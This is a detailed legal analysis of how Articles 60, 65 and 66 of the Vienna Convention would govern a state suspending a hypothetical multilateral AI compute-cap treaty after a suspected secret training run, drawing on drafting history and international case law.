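In the 1966 draft, paragraph (c) entitled any other party "to suspend the operation of the treaty with respect to itself", while paragraph (b) entitled a specially affected party only to invoke the breach as a ground for suspension. This difference remained in the text after the conference's first session in 1968. A state could have used it to argue that paragraph (c) allowed suspension at once, by the state's own decision.

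On 7 May 1969 the United Kingdom proposed new wording for paragraph (c), under which "any party other than the defaulting State" may "invoke the breach as a ground for suspending" the treaty "in whole or in part" (United Nations, *Proposals and Amendments submitted to the Plenary Conference*, 1969). The Convention uses the same language.

The written amendment came without an explanation, but its effects suggest likely reasons for it. It brought paragraph (c) into line with paragraph (b). The earlier phrase "any other party" had left open whether the violator could use its own breach to suspend the treaty, and the amendment made clear that it could not. The verb "invoke" also connects the right to Article 65, whose procedure applies to a party that invokes a ground for suspension.

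A therefore cannot suspend under paragraph (c) on the day it discovers the breach. It must first send an Article 65 notice and wait at least three months, unless special urgency shortens the period. The amendment may have delayed states less than it seems, because the 1966 draft already had a notice procedure for any party alleging a ground for suspension. But the amendment removed the best textual argument for skipping that procedure.

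The British amendment would also have added "invoke" to paragraph (a), which covers unanimous action, but the Convention still entitles the other parties "to suspend" or "to terminate". A, C, D and E could therefore argue that they need no Article 65 notice if they all agree. B would probably reply that the Convention's procedural safeguards protect an accused state however many others accuse it. The text favours the four states. If their reading is correct, unanimous action would be the fastest route in Article 60, provided the four governments could agree quickly.

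### Suspending part of a treaty

The British amendment also added the words "in whole or in part" to the 1966 version of paragraph (c). Without them, a party to a disarmament treaty might have had to choose between suspending the whole treaty and suspending none of it.

The Convention does not limit which part of a treaty a state may suspend. Waldock's 1963 draft allowed a state to suspend only the whole treaty or the provision that the violator had broken. He accepted that a state might have an argument for suspending a different provision of special concern to the violator, but he left this out because he thought it belonged to the law of reprisals (now largely the law of countermeasures). Under the final text, if B refused inspections, A could propose to suspend the cap and keep its own inspection duties in place, which Waldock's draft would not have allowed.

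In 1968 the United States proposed an amendment that would have allowed suspension or termination only as appropriate to the nature and extent of the breach and to how far the parties had already performed. The amendment covered two-party treaties and specially affected parties, but not paragraph (c). According to United Nations records, the American delegation withdrew it on the understanding that delegates would consider it together with the article on separating treaty provisions.

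That article is now Article 44, and it does not supply the missing limit. It generally requires a state to invoke a ground against the whole treaty unless the provisions concerned are separable, but it exempts Article 60. A therefore does not have to prove that the cap and the inspections are separable. A tribunal might still ask whether A's selection was fair, especially if A kept every provision that benefited it and suspended every one that burdened it.

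### The humanitarian exception

Article 60(5) bars parties from using paragraphs 1 to 3 to suspend provisions of humanitarian treaties that concern "the protection of the human person", particularly those that prohibit reprisals against the people such treaties protect. A state that holds prisoners of war, for example, may not stop treating them humanely because the enemy mistreats the prisoners it holds.

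Switzerland proposed this exception. According to the United Nations records, its delegation first proposed a narrower version orally in 1968, for humanitarian agreements involving states that had not joined the multilateral conventions against reprisals, but did not press it to a vote. On 9 May 1969 it submitted a broader text, close to the one the conference adopted. The exception restores part of Fitzmaurice's idea of self-existent obligations, since a state must perform the duties it covers even towards a violator.

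Governments might conclude an AI agreement to protect everyone alive from a catastrophe. If Article 60(5) covered such an agreement, A could not use Article 60 to suspend the cap, whatever B did. Only the treaty's own terms, another ground or the agreement of all the parties could release A. There is a serious argument that Article 60(5) would apply. If a large enough training run might produce a system that nobody can control, A's run endangers people in C, D and E, and in A itself, whether or not B has already done one. A's duty would then resemble the duty to prisoners, because people would benefit from A's restraint even after B's breach.

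The wording of Article 60(5) suggests that its exception would not cover a compute cap. It refers to protection of "the human person" and to "persons protected by such treaties". This is the language of the Geneva Conventions, under which a state owes certain treatment to prisoners, the wounded and civilians in its power. A compute cap regulates chips and training runs. It may make everyone safer, but it does not give anyone a protected status or prescribe how a state must treat them. Both Swiss proposals also mentioned reprisals, against "individuals" in 1968 and against "protected persons" in 1969.

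The structure of Article 60 supports the same conclusion. The Commission wrote paragraph (c) with disarmament in mind, and states conclude disarmament treaties to protect humanity too. The preamble to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature less than a year before the conference adopted the Convention, begins with the devastation that nuclear war would bring upon all mankind. If such a purpose were enough for Article 60(5) to apply, the exception would bar much of the suspension that paragraph (c) was meant to allow. Negotiators who want the cap to survive a breach would have to say so in the treaty, as Article 60(4) permits.

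### What A may do in the five-state treaty

If A can prove that B carried out a secret run at ten times the cap, it may act alone under paragraph (c) and propose to suspend its own duty to observe the cap in relation to all four other parties. A must notify C, D and E, but they do not have to agree. A would need their unanimous agreement to expel B, terminate the treaty or suspend it between C and D.

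After A's suspension, B would also still owe C, D and E compliance with the cap, and they would still owe it to B and to one another. But each of the three could invoke B's breach for itself. If they all did, the cap would stop operating between any of the parties, even though no one had terminated the treaty.

A can probably suspend the cap while keeping the inspections and chip declarations running, since paragraph (c) allows suspension in part. Suspending the whole treaty would free B from its duty to admit A's inspectors, just when A most wants to know what B is doing. Continued inspections would also let C, D and E see how far A had gone beyond the cap, which might persuade them not to follow.

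B would object that A was keeping the benefits of the treaty and discarding its main burden. That objection is weaker if A keeps its own sites open to inspection, because inspections are a burden too. A might be reluctant to let B's nationals watch a training run that it had started in response to B's cheating, so it could propose to suspend access for B's inspectors and continue to admit those from C, D and E. B would presumably close its sites to A's inspectors in return, so A would have to decide whether keeping its run secret from B was worth losing access to B's sites.

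## The Article 65 procedure and its special-urgency exception

If A wants to suspend the compute cap because of B's breach, Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires it to tell the other parties what it proposes and why, and give them time to object. If nobody objects, A can suspend after about three months. If any party objects, as B has good reason to, the Convention sets no date on which A may go ahead.

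Many members of the International Law Commission regarded Article 65 as a key article. A government that alleges a breach usually relies on facts that the other side disputes, and the Commission did not want the government's word to settle the matter. But states in disputes had often argued that a treaty can end only if both sides consent, and the Commission disliked that position too, because it would let the objecting state control the outcome. The procedure is an attempt to stop either side from deciding alone.

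### Notice and the three-month wait

A must send its Article 65 notice in writing to B, C, D and E. The notice must state the proposed measure, here suspension of the cap, and the reasons for it. A does not have to attach its evidence, although a bare accusation would hardly count as a reason. The notice also doesn't need a minister's signature. The International Law Commission left who may speak for a state at this stage to ordinary diplomatic practice, so A's ambassadors could deliver it.

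The waiting period starts when a party receives the notice, not when A sends it. Many treaties have a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the original text and passes on official messages. Under Article 78, a party to such a treaty is treated as having received the notice only when the depositary informs it, so a slow depositary could delay A. With four recipients, A would be safest counting from the day the last one receives the notice.

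If at least three months pass without an objection, A may carry out the suspension. But any party can object, including the one A accuses, and Article 65 does not require the objector to give reasons. E could delay the suspension for B's sake even if B said nothing.

The procedure applies to a party that "invokes" a ground for suspension, whereas the 1966 draft applied to a party that "alleges" one. According to United Nations records, the Vienna conference's main working committee adopted the new wording in 1968 on a French proposal, by 39 votes to 31 with 20 abstentions. The proposal seems to have been mostly about how to describe invalid treaties, so its effect on suspension may be accidental. Still, the change strengthens the argument that A, C, D and E need not give notice if they suspend unanimously, because they would not have to "invoke" a ground, although they would clearly be alleging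 one.

### The formal instrument, second thoughts and lost rights

Once the waiting period has passed, A must still carry out the suspension through an instrument, a formal document that it communicates to the other parties. A televised announcement by A's president would not suspend the cap. The International Law Commission wanted a formal instrument because governments had sometimes denounced treaties, or threatened to, in public statements that they never addressed to the other party. Under Article 67, if the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed the instrument, the other parties may ask A's representative for "full powers", a document that proves authority to act for the state.

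Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice or its instrument at any time before it takes effect. When the Commission consulted governments, some questioned this because a notice period gives the other parties time to adjust, and a sudden revocation could waste their preparations. The Commission thought it more important to make revocation easy. It added that the other parties would know the notice was not yet final and could plan accordingly.

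This means A risks fairly little by giving notice early. Suppose B opens the undeclared building in the fifth week and inspectors find old chips running weather forecasts. A can revoke its notice, and the cap will have stayed in operation throughout. If A waited to give notice until it was certain, the three months would start later, and A might gain little from the delay. Early notice does have a political drawback, because C, D and E may begin preparing for a world without the cap as soon as they read it.

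A state that waits too long can also lose its right to invoke a breach. Under Article 45, this happens if the state knows the facts and either expressly agrees that the treaty remains in operation or acquiesces through its conduct. The Commission had in mind a state that learns of a breach, carries on as if nothing had happened, and raises the matter much later because it wants to leave the treaty for another reason.

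Article 45 sets no fixed deadline. In 1968 Australia proposed amendments setting a limit of about twelve months for states claiming that fraud or corruption had led them into a treaty, but United Nations records show that the committee rejected both. Whether A has acquiesced therefore depends on the circumstances, and above all on good faith.

The final rule is more favorable to a state in A's position than an earlier draft. Under Waldock's 1963 version, a state would also have lost its right if it had "accepted benefits or enforced obligations" under the treaty after learning of the breach. Every demand to inspect B's sites would have been an attempt to enforce an obligation, so A would have had to choose between demanding inspections and keeping its right to suspend. The Convention omits those words, so A can keep pressing B to comply, although it would be wise to reserve its right to suspend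 in writing. A can also take time to investigate, because acquiescence requires knowledge of the facts and an unexplained power draw is weak evidence of a breach.

When the Soviet Union joined the Convention in 1986, it declared that it did not consider itself bound by the rule on acquiescence. That probably leaves Russia freer to invoke a treaty partner's old breach, and the partner freer to invoke Russia's. But the International Court of Justice had already applied the underlying principle in two cases before the Convention existed, so the reservation may have little effect.

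### What happens after an objection

If B objects, Article 65(3) requires the parties to look for a solution through the methods in Article 33 of the UN Charter, which include negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration and court proceedings. The parties may choose among them, and Article 33 sets no deadline. The Commission's 1966 draft added no further procedure, because many governments would not accept one that could end in a binding decision against their will.

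In 1968 thirteen states, including Denmark, Lebanon, Peru and Tunisia, proposed adding a way to settle disputes that the parties could not resolve themselves. Either side could demand conciliation, in which a panel hears both sides and suggests a settlement. If that failed, either side could demand binding arbitration. If each step took the full time allowed, the conciliators would have reported 21 months after the objection, and appointing the arbitrators alone could have taken another year.

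Delegates disagreed sharply over this. The United Nations' *72nd meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) records that, in the debate of 15 May 1968, Italy's delegate called the article the keystone of the convention and thought the Commission had left its work unfinished. Tanzania's delegate, Mr Warioba, opposed compulsory procedures. He noted that only about forty states had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and that most had attached conditions that deprived their acceptance of effect. He also complained that the proposals treated the state making a claim as if it were always in the wrong, and that the procedure was so long that a malicious objector could stop a state with a good claim from ever acting on it.

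The conference compromised in 1969 on Article 66, which lets either side take a dispute about *jus cogens* to the International Court of Justice. For any other dispute about Part V, including one about material breach, either side may start conciliation if the dispute is still unresolved twelve months after the objection. An Annex to the Convention sets the later deadlines.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since B's objection |
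|---|---|---|
| A and B look for a solution | 12 months | 365 |
| A requests conciliation, and each side appoints two conciliators | 60 days | 425 |
| The four conciliators choose a chairman | 60 days | 485 |
| The conciliation commission reports | 12 months | 850 |

So the process can take 850 days, or about two years and four months, even if A requests conciliation on the first possible day and everyone meets the deadlines. If B refuses to appoint its conciliators, the UN Secretary-General has a further 60 days to appoint them, and another 60 to appoint a chairman if the four conciliators cannot agree on one. That brings the maximum to 970 days. B could also wait until the end of the three-month notice period before objecting. A would then receive the report between about 940 and 1,060 days after B received the notice, unless the two sides agreed to extend the time for appointments.

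A commission could report well before its deadline, but neither side can demand conciliation during the first twelve months. The report is also not binding. Under the Annex, even its conclusions on the facts and the law are only recommendations. The commission may suggest steps that would make a settlement easier, but it cannot order B to stop training or A to keep to the cap in the meantime. An American proposal of 1968 would have created a standing Commission on Treaty Disputes with power to order such provisional measures, but the Convention has nothing similar.

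The parties can write a faster procedure into their own treaty, because Article 65(4) preserves any dispute-settlement rules that already bind them. Croatia and Slovenia received a ruling eleven months after Croatia's termination notice, since the arbitrators were already in place. An AI agreement could name a standing panel and require it to rule within weeks.

### Why the conciliation clock may never start

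Even this slow procedure would be unavailable in many of the disputes that matter most for AI. China and Russia have reservations to Article 66, and the United States, France and India are not parties to the Convention. The International Court of Justice also held in 2006, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, that Article 66 does not reflect customary law.

A state can still take another to conciliation if both accept Article 66, as Britain and Germany do. But none of Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States could take any of the others to conciliation without that state's consent.

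If A and B are in that group, the 850 days no longer apply, leaving only an open-ended duty to seek a solution. B would say that A must keep talking. A would reply that, with no further procedure to follow, the parties can reach a deadlock sooner. Which of them is right depends on what A may do while an objection is unresolved.

### Special urgency

Article 65(2) allows a waiting period shorter than three months "in cases of special urgency". Neither the Convention nor the International Law Commission's commentary defines the phrase or gives an example.

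The conference did not define "special urgency" either. United Nations records show that Japan proposed deleting the exception in 1968, which would have made three months the minimum in every case. Switzerland left the exception out of its redraft of the whole article. The United States wanted to keep it but add that the period must always be long enough for the other parties to object. Japan withdrew its amendment, the United States did not press its own to a vote, and the conference did not adopt the Swiss redraft. The Convention repeats the Commission's wording.

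No international court appears to have settled what "special urgency" means. Croatia could have raised the question in 2015, when it stopped performing on the day it gave notice, but the tribunal found that Croatia had no right to terminate, so the length of the notice made no difference.

The three-month waiting period gives the other parties time to check the claim, reply to it and perhaps correct any breach. This suggests that a case is urgent if waiting that long would cause harm that a later suspension could not repair. The word "special" suggests that A must show more than the usual dangers of a broken treaty. Any party to a disarmament treaty could say that it feels unsafe while a violator arms, and if that were enough, the exception would cover nearly every serious breach of such a treaty.

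Suspending the cap only allows A to start a training run of its own; it does not stop B's. Suppose A learns that B will finish in six weeks a model capable of attacking A's power grid, and A's engineers believe they need an equally capable model to find the weak points first. A would have to explain why starting in two weeks rather than thirteen would make a real difference. Its argument would be good if its own run took a month, but much weaker if the run took a year. A may also lose less than the full eleven weeks if it can buy and declare chips, prepare data and test its software during the notice period without breaking the treaty.

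A would at first have to judge the urgency itself, since the Convention gives nobody else that task. Its judgment would not bind the other parties. B could object that the case was not urgent, and a conciliation commission or tribunal might later agree with B. A would then have acted too early, even if B's breach was real and material.

Article 65 also sets no minimum period for an urgent notice. The American amendment would have ruled out a period too short for any reply, and the same limit seems to follow from the text. Paragraph 2 allows a party to act only if no other party has objected, which makes little sense unless the others have had a chance to object. The Commission wrote in its commentary that the other parties must have a reasonable period to reply, and it treated special urgency as an exception to the three-month minimum. Two weeks might be reasonable for five governments that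 had been arguing about the building for months, but an hour would be too short.

More fundamentally, the exception shortens the notice period but does not remove the other party's right to object. If A gives fourteen days' notice and B objects on the second day, the parties must seek a solution under Article 33 of the UN Charter, just as they would after ordinary notice. The exception does not speed up that process or shorten the twelve months before conciliation.

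When a party objects, special urgency therefore helps only by making the objection come sooner. If B would otherwise have waited until the last day of a three-month period to object, a fourteen-day notice saves A about eleven weeks in a process that may last more than two years. The exception would be far more useful if the other parties were likely to stay silent, perhaps because the violator had openly admitted the breach.

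### Must A observe the cap while the dispute continues?

The Convention does not answer this directly, and lawyers can defend several positions. On the standstill reading, A must keep performing until the dispute is over. Article 65(2) lets A carry out its proposed measure if no party has objected, which implies that it may not do so if one has. The International Law Commission described the substantive rights as subordinate to the procedure. Waldock's 1963 report placed the burden on the party claiming that a treaty no longer bound it, so any doubt should count in favour of continued performance.

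That reading benefits a violator. B could break the cap, object to A's notice and negotiate slowly while A stayed below the limit for years, so in practice the treaty would restrain only the party that had complied.

According to United Nations records, Uruguay proposed in 1968 that a party alleging a material breach could suspend the treaty at once, in whole or in part, and argue about it afterwards. The party would have lost this right if it refused to accept the UN Charter's duties of peaceful settlement for the resulting dispute.

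The United States proposed a more elaborate procedure, which would have let the injured party suspend all or part of the treaty despite an objection, after giving notice and waiting the usual period. The party could have suspended the whole treaty if the alleged breach would frustrate the treaty's object and purpose. Otherwise, it could have suspended only the provisions allegedly breached and those closely connected with them. The accused party could have asked a tribunal, or the proposed Commission on Treaty Disputes, to order changes to the suspension. For grounds other than breach, the proposal generally required performance to continue.

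Under that proposal, A could have exceeded the cap after three months instead of waiting for a report that might take 850 days. The safeguard would have worked less well for an AI agreement than for most treaties. A tribunal can order a state to readmit inspectors or restore a trade concession, but if A finished a large training run before the order arrived, the tribunal could order A not to use the model but could not undo the training.

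Japan and Switzerland proposed the opposite rule, that the treaty should remain in operation during the dispute unless the parties agreed otherwise or the body hearing the case allowed a suspension. The Swiss text would also have given a state that had given notice and met an objection six months to go to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration. If it did neither, it would have been taken to have abandoned its claim.

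The sponsors withdrew or postponed all these texts in 1968, and none appears in the Convention. Their absence is weak evidence for either side, because A could argue that the conference declined to require a standstill, and B could argue just as strongly that it declined to permit provisional suspension.

According to the Commission's commentary, if the parties have tried the Article 33 methods and reached a deadlock, each government must assess the situation and act "as good faith demands". Either may also take the dispute to the competent UN body. The commentary therefore suggests that B cannot prolong the standstill indefinitely by continuing to object.

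Both sides in the 1968 debate recognised that the draft left the last step to governments. In the United Nations record, Tanzania's delegate defended the arrangement as fair and effective. He asked why anyone should suppose that states would act in bad faith, and expected very few disputes to reach that step. Denmark's delegate, Mrs Adamsen, thought the draft would let a state complete the required steps, then judge its own case and stop applying the treaty. She wanted an impartial third party to decide.

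Article 66, which was added later, complicates this. If conciliation is available and either side wants it, A can hardly claim a deadlock before the conciliators have reported. Once B has rejected their report, however, the Commission's 1966 remark still applies. If a reservation rules out conciliation, a deadlock may come much earlier, perhaps after a few months of serious talks in which B refuses all access to the building.

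The most defensible reading is probably that A must observe the cap while there is a real prospect of a solution, and may suspend once there is none. This gives an objection under Article 65 some effect without giving B a permanent veto. But a tribunal that took the standstill reading literally could disagree, and A would have to show that it had genuinely tried to settle.

On a narrower view, the treaty stays fully in operation until the procedure ends, but A may withhold some performance in the meantime as a countermeasure. In a 1978 dispute between the United States and France, an arbitral tribunal said that international law, as it then stood, did not prohibit countermeasures while the two states were negotiating. France had stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States had responded with measures against French airlines.

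The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow an injured state to suspend performance of its obligations as a countermeasure, under certain conditions. It must call on the responsible state to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights before announcing them or offering to negotiate. The countermeasure must be directed only at the responsible state, be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, leave the injured state able to resume performance.

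That last condition causes the most trouble for a compute cap. A wants only to exceed the cap, but a training run above it would also break A's promise to C, D and E. A countermeasure could therefore excuse A for turning away B's inspectors, but not for exceeding the cap.

### Sending the notice after a complaint

If A skips the procedure, starts its own run above the cap and says nothing until B complains, it can still send its notice in answer to the complaint under Article 65(5), unless it has already lost its right by acquiescing.

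The International Law Commission included this rule because a state may not think of invoking a ground until another state accuses it of a violation, possibly in front of a tribunal. Its examples were error, impossibility of performance and a change of circumstances, where a government might honestly not have realized that it needed to invoke anything. A state that has watched another party's building for months and secretly decided to respond is less sympathetic, but the paragraph has no exception for breach.

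This rule says that a state's earlier silence does not prevent it from giving notice, but not that the notice takes effect from an earlier date or that the state may skip the waiting period. The text therefore gives only limited support to an argument by A that notice is not a condition of lawful suspension. A could reason that if B committed a material breach, A had a sound ground from the beginning, and it would be strange if late notice turned a justified response into a violation.

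On the more natural reading, A's three months begin when B receives the late notice. A's training run remains a breach until A has lawfully suspended the treaty, unless something else excuses it. Article 65(5) thus preserves A's claim against B but gives A no defence for what it did before sending the notice.

### States outside the Convention

These rules bind the United States, France and India only to the extent that they are also customary international law. Within a year of each other, two courts considered whether they are and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

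The EU's Court of Justice considered Article 65 in *Racke* (1998). Racke, a German company, imported wine from Kosovo and expected to pay reduced duties under a 1980 agreement between the European Community and Yugoslavia. In November 1991, as war spread in Yugoslavia, the Community suspended the agreement's trade concessions because of a fundamental change of circumstances. German customs then demanded the normal duty. Racke argued that the suspension was unlawful, partly because the Community had not followed Article 65.

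The Convention did not bind the Community as a treaty, so the Court had to consider customary law. It noted that the Community and its member states had publicly announced in October 1991 that they might end the agreement. The Court accepted that these statements might not meet the standard of Article 65, but it upheld the suspension, holding that the article's specific procedural requirements were not part of customary law.

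The International Court of Justice had seemed more favourable to the procedure in 1997. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, it noted that both parties agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect customary international law.

The two judgments conflict less than they appear to. *Racke* was about the detailed requirements, while the International Court was concerned with broader principles based on good faith. A state could have a customary duty to warn its treaty partners, explain its reasons and listen to their reply, without having to wait exactly three months or send a particular kind of document. *Racke* is also a limited precedent, because the European Court of Justice gave almost no reasons on this point, was checking only for manifest error by the Community, and was dealing with a change of circumstances rather than a breach.

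The drafters' comments support the view that the details of the procedure were new. Waldock wrote in 1963 that nearly all commentators made the right to leave a treaty depend to some extent on procedural requirements, which suggests that the core of the rule already existed. But he also called it a delicate task to devise requirements that a diplomatic conference might accept. The Commission later described its text as the most that governments could agree on and as a "valuable step forward", which is not how lawyers usually describe a rule that states already follow.

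If A is outside the Convention, it probably has to give B and the other parties notice, reasons and a fair opportunity to answer, but it may have more freedom over timing. The United States gave Russia 60 days' notice before suspending the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

The effect of an objection is less certain. The UN Charter requires all member states to settle their disputes peacefully, but this does not clearly oblige a state to keep performing a treaty while it negotiates. That obligation, if it exists, comes from the wording of Article 65, and after *Racke* a state outside the Convention can reasonably argue that the wording does not bind it. B would answer that a duty to listen means little if A may act the next day whatever it hears. A would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that it had held real talks and had a reason for ending them.

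## Acting on suspicion: proof, timing and the cost of error

Article 60 allows a state to respond only if a breach has actually occurred, so a reasonable belief is not enough. Suppose A suspends the compute cap because of the power draw and the missing chip shipment, but it later emerges that B was smelting aluminium in the building and that the chips had never left a foreign port. A had no ground for suspension, however careful its analysts were. If B really did train a model at ten times the cap, A had a ground even if it was partly guessing.

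A decides for itself, without prior review, whether B has committed a material breach, and it may have to defend that decision years later if a court or tribunal has jurisdiction. In its 2001 commentary on countermeasures, the International Law Commission warned that a state relying on its own assessment does so at its own risk and may be responsible if the assessment is wrong. A former Pakistani law minister, writing in the newspaper Dawn in July 2026, applied the same principle to suspending treaties. The Commission's 2001 articles list several circumstances that excuse an otherwise wrongful act, including distress and necessity, but they do not include honest mistake.

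### Who must prove the breach, and how well

The burden of proof falls on A, because the International Court of Justice generally requires the party that alleges a fact to prove it. B therefore does not have to show that its building complies with the treaty. But neither the Vienna Convention nor the Commission's commentary on Article 60 specifies how strong A's proof must be.

The International Court of Justice has never settled on one standard of proof for every case. In 2007, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for Bosnia's charge of genocide against Serbia because the charge was so grave. A charge of conducting a secret training run would be much less serious, so a tribunal might accept somewhat weaker evidence.

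The Court's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms* suggests that A should not count on much leniency. In October 1987 a missile hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait, and in April 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms within days of each incident, claiming self-defence. The Court held that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. Other mines from the same area carried serial numbers matching Iranian stock, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" evidence that Iran was responsible for the mine strike. It rejected the American justification, but dismissed Iran's claim for other reasons.

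The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 is more helpful to A. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The Court reasoned that a victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state's control of its territory prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, as it often does. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court inferred that Albania must have known about the minefield. It also held that control of territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof, and that the inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

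B controls the undeclared building in the same way, so A could ask for the same latitude, but A's evidence is still thin. A steady power draw could come from a forbidden training run, but also from an aluminium smelter or from a data centre that runs existing models for customers, which the cap allows. The missing chips may be in the building or in a warehouse elsewhere. To rule out the innocent explanations, A would need evidence such as purchases of the networking equipment that links thousands of chips for a single training run, or a former employee's account of the run.

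A could strengthen its case by alleging a narrower breach that is easier to prove. To prove that B's declaration was incomplete, A would only have to show that B has chips it did not declare. A refused inspection at a declared site would be even easier to prove. A claim about the size of a training run would probably lead to a dispute between experts, as the American claim about the range of a Russian missile did before the INF Treaty ended.

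A's intelligence service may also refuse to reveal how it measured the power draw. In the Corfu case, Britain withheld some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court did not hold this against it. But those orders concerned Albania's complaint against Britain, not anything Britain had to prove. A tribunal cannot give weight to evidence it has not seen, so A's secrecy would mostly weaken its own case.

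### Preparations are not yet a breach

Even if A correctly detects what B is doing, it may react before B has broken any rule. Hungary made this mistake on the Danube. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of dams and locks, with power plants at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. As environmental opposition grew in Hungary, the government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia designed a substitute, Variant C, that would divert the river on its own territory, and began building it in November 1991.

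On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia would end on 25 May, six days later. Among other grounds, it cited as a breach Variant C, Czechoslovakia's plan to divert the Danube. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October and sent most of its water into a canal. After Czechoslovakia split up, Slovakia and Hungary agreed to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which gave its judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* in September 1997.

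By nine votes to six, the Court held that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to proceed with the works. It distinguished a wrongful act from the preparations for it, and Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the construction if the two governments had reached an agreement. Czechoslovakia breached the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992. Hungary's termination was therefore "premature". Hungary had suffered no injury from Czechoslovakia's acts when it gave notice or when the notice was to take effect, and the later breach did not make the earlier notice valid.

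The Court added that Hungary would have failed even if the diversion had come first. Czechoslovakia had resorted to Variant C because Hungary unlawfully refused to build its share of the project, and this prejudiced Hungary's right to terminate. A would have a similar problem if it had first turned away B's inspectors and B had hidden its chips in response. The reasoning concerns breaches that a state's own misconduct helped cause, so it shouldn't prevent A from acting merely because A once filed a late declaration.

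Hungary had also tried to justify its 1989 decision by pleading necessity, a defence for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It feared for its drinking water and the river's ecology. The Court accepted that a state's natural environment could be an essential interest, but held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. A would face the same objection if it claimed it had to exceed the cap because B might be training a dangerous model.

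A data centre is even more ambiguous as a preparation than Variant C, since B could use it in many lawful ways. Suppose B is preparing a run at ten times the cap at the undeclared site, and A somehow watches every stage.

| What B does | Duty breached | Does A have a ground under Article 60? |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the halls and connects the power supply | None | No |
| Installs a large number of chips without declaring them | Chip declarations | Probably |
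| Starts the training run | Chip declarations, but not yet the cap | Probably, but only for the declarations |
| Continues the run past the limit | Chip declarations and the cap | Yes, once the excess is serious enough |

If the cap limits the total computation used to train a model, B breaches it only when the run exceeds that total. A run that uses 5% of the allowance each day stays within the cap for twenty days. A notice sent on the tenth day and based solely on the cap would be premature, even if A had obtained B's plan to continue the run for two hundred days.

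A could argue that B was already violating its duty of good faith under Article 26, which the International Law Commission thought covered acts calculated to frustrate a treaty's purpose. The argument is reasonable but hard to make after *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, where a majority of the Court treated Czechoslovakia's works as preparations that it could have abandoned, even though their purpose was fairly obvious. A would have a stronger case if B openly announced that it would no longer observe the cap, because that would be a repudiation, which A could invoke at once. A state that hides its plans may therefore be safer from Article 60 than one that declares them.

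Negotiators could close much of this gap by prohibiting some of the preparations. If the treaty banned connecting more than a certain number of advanced chips outside a declared site, B would breach it before training began, and A could start the notice period weeks or months earlier.

### The response must be connected to the breach

Greece lost a case in 2011 partly because it could not connect its conduct to the breach it cited. It had long disputed the use of the name "Macedonia" by its northern neighbour, now called North Macedonia. In an Interim Accord of 1995, Greece promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. In April 2008, after Greece objected, NATO declined to invite the country to join. North Macedonia sued, and the International Court of Justice held that Greece had broken its promise.

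Greece argued in the alternative that its neighbour had violated the accord first. It relied on Article 60, on the law of countermeasures and on an older principle that a party need not perform while the other fails to. But the Court found only one proven violation, a Macedonian army regiment's use of a prohibited symbol, which had stopped in 2004. The Court held that this was not a material breach and that Greece had failed to show that its action in 2008 was a response to it.

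A therefore can't count on justifying its suspension with a violation by B that it discovers afterwards. Suppose A suspends the cap because of the suspected training run, the suspicion proves false, and A then learns that B once left a small batch of chips out of a declaration. On the Court's reasoning, A would have to show that it suspended the cap in response to that omission, which it didn't know about at the time. A would be safest complaining in writing about each suspected breach as it learns of it, and naming in the Article 65 notice every breach on which it relies.

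If Greece's third argument, *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, existed as a separate defence, A could stop performing as soon as B stopped, without giving Article 65 notice and perhaps without proving that the breach was material. The Court did not decide whether international law still recognises the principle, because Greece had not proved the facts it needed to rely on it. Judge Bruno Simma, who later sat on the Croatia/Slovenia tribunal, wrote separately that the Court should have rejected it. In his view, Article 60 fully regulates what a party may do under the law of treaties when another party fails to perform, and leaves no separate defence of non-performance.

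Simma's view fits the Convention's closed list of grounds better, and a free-standing right to stop performing would make the conditions in Articles 60 and 65 easy to avoid. The opposite view still has some support. Judge Anzilotti endorsed the principle in 1937, and the Commission's 2001 commentary described it as a feature of certain mutual obligations, not as a general excuse for wrongful acts. A could argue that the five states' promises to observe the cap are mutual obligations of that kind. But it would be relying on a principle that the Court has declined to confirm, and B's lawyers would cite Simma's opinion against it.

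### India puts the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance"

In April 2025 India took two days to act on a contested accusation, and a ruling on whether it could do so came sixteen months later. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, brokered by the World Bank, divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India may use the three eastern rivers freely. The three western rivers are mainly for Pakistan, although India may build hydroelectric plants on them within strict limits.

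Two of those plants, Kishanganga and Ratle, were already in dispute. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025), Pakistan requested arbitration under the treaty on 19 August 2016, and on 4 October India asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert, an engineer, to examine essentially the same questions. The Bank paused both processes that December and lifted the pause in 2022. The arbitrators sit as a five-member Court of Arbitration under the treaty, chaired by the American law professor Sean D. Murphy. Newspapers often attribute its rulings to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which is only the secretariat.

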